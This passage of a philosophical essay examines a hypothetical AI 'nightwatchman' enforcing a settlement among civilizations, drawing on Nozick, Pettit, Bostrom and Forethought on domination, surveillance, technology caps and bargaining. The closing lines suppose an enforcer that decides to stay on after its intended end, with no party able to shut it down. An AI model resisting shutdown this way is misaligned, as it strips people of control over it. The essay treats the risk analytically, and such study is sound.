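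According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, that state's job is to stop communities from attacking one another and to protect each person's right to leave a community that no longer suits them. A settlement among civilizations might do only the first. Someone born in the religious group's galaxies may not want to live under its law, but an enforcer that only keeps the groups apart will not help them, and might even stop their ship at the border. To protect such people, the settlement would have to require every party to let them leave and at least one other party to take them in. The enforcer would also have to inspect each party's territory to check that the party was not preventing anyone from leaving. A party's autonomy can therefore conflict with the autonomy of the people in it.

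Nozick also limits a state's power over people who never consented to it. He calls this "fundamental coercive power" and argues that its legitimacy can come only from moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. A ban on conquest meets this standard because nobody has a right to conquer a neighbour, but a ban on better computers meets it only if building them endangers others. Nozick allowed some bans on merely risky activities, but he held that the people who gain safety from such a ban must compensate those it disadvantages. A party that lost heavily under a technology cap could reasonably ask for more galaxies in return.

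### A master who never interferes

Political philosophers have long asked whether unused power takes away anyone's freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the question with a master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to keep his master happy becomes freer still. Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition reject this conclusion. For Pettit, people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The master has that capacity even when he leaves his slaves alone, and republicans call this domination.

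Another of the encyclopedia's examples is closer to a settlement. An empire gives a colony's people no say in their government but rarely interferes with them. They win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. They now face more interference but have more freedom in the republican sense.

An enforcer that nobody can defeat might leave the parties alone for a billion years because none of them ever breaks the rules, but they would still have lived under its power the whole time. Joseph Priestley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, made a similar point about Britain's lightly governed American colonies in 1769, arguing that if the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last. Similarly, an enforcer strong enough to stop a party's fleet is probably strong enough to take its galaxies.

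How bad this would be depends on what makes power arbitrary. On one account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone, reliably control it and would still do so under very different circumstances. A goal-limited enforcer might meet this standard better than any human government. Forethought similarly calls strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code a "crux", and says it would probably oppose the proposal without them.

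Those guarantees would have to last as long as the enforcer did. At the invented rate used earlier, the mandate had a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades, which few people would call reliable.

On the other account, power is arbitrary unless the people under it control it. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. The founders of a settlement would hand over power in much the same way, but they couldn't take it back at a day's notice, as Andrea can with her key.

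Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) explains why that difference matters so much to Pettit. For Pettit, the kindness or moral convictions of the powerful don't end domination, because the powerful may change their minds. He therefore requires an outside check. For a government, that check is ultimately the people's readiness to resist it through voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution. Revolution against an unbeatable enforcer would be hopeless, and the enforcer could ignore the other forms of resistance unless its own goals led it to respond to them.

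Simpson notes that Pettit also accepts an inner check that disables, as a phobia does. An enforcer whose design made it unable to seize a galaxy, not just unwilling, might qualify. This exception suits an enforcer with a frozen mind much better than one that keeps redesigning itself, since a redesign might remove the inability. But a frozen enforcer also most needs a technology cap. So before technology matures, the parties may have to choose between giving up control over their own development and living under a power whose limits they can't be sure of.

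Some philosophers think "domination" is only an obscure name for insecurity about interference. If they are right, an enforcer that very reliably kept to its mandate would take away hardly any freedom until it acted. Whether they are right matters less over billions of years, because a power that could interfere at will would have a very long time to start.

A technology cap could be oppressive even if it involved no domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community in which well-known, non-arbitrary rules regulate life down to the tiniest detail. Nobody in it is subject to anyone's whims, but most people wouldn't want to live there. An enforcer might likewise apply the cap predictably and impartially for a billion years, and the parties would still be unable to decide what to become.

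### Surveillance and lock-in

Forethought concedes that a nightwatchman would plausibly make the future worse for some people, because it conflicts with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy. The nightwatchman would have to notice any attempt to build a superweapon, send out a spacecraft or stop its surveillance.

Forethought describes the proposal as a lock-in event, one that would fix part of the future more or less permanently. A code that was too broad and too hard to change might end moral and social progress, and Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. Dangerous parties would find ways around a code that was too narrow, and would rewrite one that was too easy to change.

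It defends the nightwatchman as perhaps close to the least lock-in that would avoid a catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions are to give up on diversity and use the whole universe for one purpose, or to let an immensely wise AI make every important decision in every star system. Either would leave the parties less freedom. But this comparison is too favourable to the nightwatchman, because a party that refused to sign would more likely keep its own weapons and accept the risks.

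Stone's enforcer would be more intrusive because it would also oversee communications. The free will he worries about includes the ability to reflect on one's values and set goals. An enforcer that read everyone's messages could affect even that ability, since people may avoid certain subjects when they know they are being monitored.

The smaller a dangerous project can be, the more an enforcer has to watch. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered a technology that would let a few people destroy a civilization using ordinary materials. Punishing them afterwards would be pointless, so the authorities would have to catch them while they were still preparing. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that streamed constantly to AI systems, which would alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom thought surveillance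 on this scale might save a civilization facing such a technology, but could also help a tyrant.

Forethought compares its nightwatchman to these tags but hopes it would need to watch only large-scale industry. Monitoring could also be looser where violations would do little harm, as when a few people avoid their galactic taxes, but it would have to be extremely thorough for vacuum decay.

Forethought wouldn't trust any government with this power today, because equipment that can find terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably narrow remits. Such a limit would protect the parties from misuse of what the nightwatchman saw, but it would do less for someone who objected to being watched at all.

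### Why a cap favours some values

People with very different values often want the same things while their technology is limited. Nearly everyone wants to cure diseases, for example. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this agreement will probably break down as technology improves. Some people think a good life is one with as much pleasure as possible, and others think it is one in which people get what they want. Both groups can support curing diseases. But with advanced technology, the first group might create minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the second group might consider worse than ordinary lives.

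A technology cap would have its largest effect where the parties disagree. If the enforcer set it just above the level needed to end disease and poverty, every party would keep the improvements they all wanted. But a party whose main ambitions lay beyond that level would lose much more than one already satisfied at that level.

A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a settlement. Two parties are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy 40 per cent of everything, so each can expect on average to get 30 per cent of the original total by fighting. Each party values a share in proportion to the share's size. Without a cap, both would accept any split that gives each at least 30 per cent, from 30–70 to 70–30.

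Now suppose the settlement needs a cap that costs the first party nothing but removes 60 per cent of the value of the second party's share. The second party will sign only if its share *x* satisfies

0.4*x* ≥ 0.3,

which means that it needs at least 75 per cent. The first party still needs 30 per cent, and the two together can't have 105 per cent. No split works, and both lose a settlement that they would have preferred to war.

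The next table shows how the range of possible splits narrows as the cap becomes more costly to the second party.

| Value the cap removes from the second party's share | Smallest share it will accept | Shares for it that suit both parties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30–70% |
| 30% | 43% | 43–70% |
| 50% | 60% | 60–70% |
| About 57% | 70% | 70% only |
| 60% | 75% | none |

The first party can compensate the second for a loss of up to about 57 per cent by taking a smaller share, much as Nozick would require. Beyond that it has nothing more to offer. If a cap hurt both parties equally, no split could satisfy both once each lost more than 40 per cent, because each would then need more than half.

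The example assumes that whoever won the war would be free of the cap. If the winner had to restrict its own technology anyway, perhaps for fear of rebels, fighting would also be worth less to it, and the original range of splits would return.

It also assumes that twice as many resources are twice as good. Forethought's essay on early agreements gives an example in which the United States and China value each tenfold increase in resources equally. If one of them wins a decisive advantage, it gets 10,000 units and the other gets one. At even odds, each values a guaranteed 100 units as much as the gamble, so they can agree on any split that gives each at least 100 of the 10,000 units. If a cap made 60 per cent of one country's resources useless to it, its minimum would rise only to 250 units, and a deal would still be easy. A deal would be harder with parties for which ten times as many happy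 minds would be ten times as good, and a cap may well hurt them most.

### Signing before anyone knows the cost

Some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain, which is Forethought's main reason for considering early agreements. A settlement with a cap could be one of these deals. Suppose the two parties in the bargaining example know the cap will hurt one of them but don't yet know which. An even split will be worth 0.2 to the party the cap hurts and 0.5 to the other. If each party thinks it has an even chance of being the one hurt, it expects the split to be worth 0.35, which is better than the 0.3 from fighting, so both sign. Once they learn which party the cap hurts, that party would rather fight, but the enforcer prevents it.

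The unlucky party might be like someone who buys fire insurance and then never has a fire. Forethought distinguishes this kind of regret from a more serious one, in which people realise they reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, who were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. A party that gave up technologies it hadn't yet imagined might make a similar mistake.

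Forethought suggests several safeguards for early deals, such as letting people stake only a fraction of their future resources, perhaps a tenth, and having the deals cover who owns resources but not how owners use them. It would still consider specific restrictions on uses such as building weapons. An agreement to divide the galaxies could satisfy both safeguards, but a general technology cap could not, because it only restricts use.

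As a further safeguard, an AI system chosen in advance could cancel a deal that one side had seriously misjudged. Cancelling a settlement would be much harder than cancelling a contract between two people, who can usually get their money back. Cancelling a division of the galaxies after a million years would leave the parties with everything they had built in the meantime, but without an enforcer.

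### Can founders bind their descendants?

At 30 years to a generation, a settlement that lasted a billion years would bind about 33 million generations, only one of which would have agreed to it. If the founders lived indefinitely, they would be binding later versions of themselves, who might have little in common with them. Forethought expects that some people will enhance their bodies, while others will become digital and redesign themselves in many different ways. It compares moral reflection to a long walk, in which two people who set off in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. The founders therefore can't estimate how much their descendants would lose under a cap, though they can estimate the loss to people who share their own values.

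In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation has the right to bind the next, and that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, and that regular lapses would lead to violent struggles over property. His reply fits a settlement well, because the parties' descendants would inherit galaxies along with the rules, and every lapse would bring back the commitment problem the enforcer was meant to solve.

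Nozick's test gives a more useful answer because it doesn't depend on who signed. Founders can forbid their descendants to conquer their neighbours, since the descendants would have no right to do that anyway. They have much less authority to stop their descendants from inventing. A danger to others might justify a cap in the settlement's first thousand years, but the founders can't know that the same danger will still exist a million years later.

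### Replies that a cap weakens

Life without an enforcer may also leave little autonomy. A party with nine equal neighbours faces 502 possible coalitions of two or more, any of which might overpower it. Simpson argues that, on Pettit's definition of freedom, people who live among others are never free, however peaceful everyone is, because the others could always join forces against them. He considers this a reason to reject the definition. If he is right about what it implies, adding an enforcer reduces the number of possible masters from 502 to one.

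Simpson says the most plausible defence of Pettit is that only a single will can dominate. To test for domination, we hold everyone else's intentions fixed and consider what one agent could do. While all of a party's neighbours are peaceful, none of them dominates it, because none could find an ally. The enforcer needs no ally, so by this test it dominates a party that no one dominated before.

The comparison with life without an enforcer also depends on how dangerous that life would be, which depends on how strongly space favours defenders. The reply also doesn't help a party that loses too much under a cap. The second party in the bargaining example prefers war even after comparing it with the settlement.

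Having fewer rules would help limit interference, but even one broad rule can forbid a great deal. Forethought proposes three rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. To apply the rule about suffering, the enforcer may have to judge how a party treats the minds it creates in its own galaxies. A single rule against using anything the enforcer doesn't understand could forbid most future technology.

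If every serious threat needed large industry, the enforcer could watch only large industry and leave most of life private. Fast probes and weapons that use the energy of a star might need industry on that scale. This limited surveillance could also be enough to enforce a resource cap, because large holdings of matter and energy are hard to hide. It would not be enough to enforce a ceiling on AI capability, since a very capable system might use little power. To enforce that ceiling everywhere, the enforcer would need something much closer to Bostrom's tags.

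The parties could also amend the rules by vote, which would give them some of the control that Pettit asks for. Forethought leaves open who should have a vote. If every party must agree, the rules will rarely change. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a good amendment, the amendment passes about 35 per cent of the time with ten parties and about once in 38,000 attempts with 100.

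Majority voting would make change easier but could leave some parties permanently outvoted. If each person had a vote, a party that created trillions of digital minds could outvote everyone else. If each party had one vote, those that lost nothing under a technology cap could keep it in place forever, and would have good reason to, because it would hold back their rivals.

### Replies that survive a cap

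The parties could expand in stages, pausing after each to look for problems. Each stage might increase everyone's resources tenfold. Humanity would need about thirteen such stages to get from its present energy use to the Sun's entire output, so it could learn a great deal before anyone left for another star.

They could also review the terms at each stage. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. It cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. But whichever side has become stronger by the time of a review can demand better terms, so both sides may race to get ahead. A temporary technology cap would slow this race between one review and the next.

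A temporary cap is also much easier to accept. Suppose the cap removes 60 per cent of the value of the second party's share while it lasts, and nothing afterwards. If about 5 per cent of what that party values lies after the end date, a 30–70 split is possible again. If half does, the second party will accept any share above about 43 per cent.

The founders would have to write the end of the cap into the enforcer's mandate from the start, because the parties that benefited from the cap could block a later vote to end it. They would probably also need to tie the end to evidence that technology had matured rather than to a date, since an enforcer that relied on the cap could lose its lead if the cap ended too early. A resource cap could then replace it. This is probably the best way to combine a cap with most of the autonomy that the settlement promised, but it works only if technology does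 mature and someone can recognise that it has.

The enforcer might switch itself off once the expansion of the universe had moved the parties too far apart to attack one another. Forethought argues that on plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of lives might come after this separation, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. The fraction would be even smaller if civilization lay dormant for billions of years first. Switching off the enforcer would also end any remaining cap. But nobody could then stop a party from causing enormous suffering within its own territory.

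How the galaxies were first divided would determine whether the enforcer could safely switch off. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together, so the expansion of the universe will never separate them. If two parties shared a group like this, they would still be within reach of each other when the enforcer switched off, and the stronger could attack the weaker. The founders could avoid this by giving each group of galaxies to a single party.

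The parties would also need to be sure that the enforcer would switch off. The wait could be about 150 billion years, and if the enforcer then decided to stay on, no party would be strong enough to shut it down.
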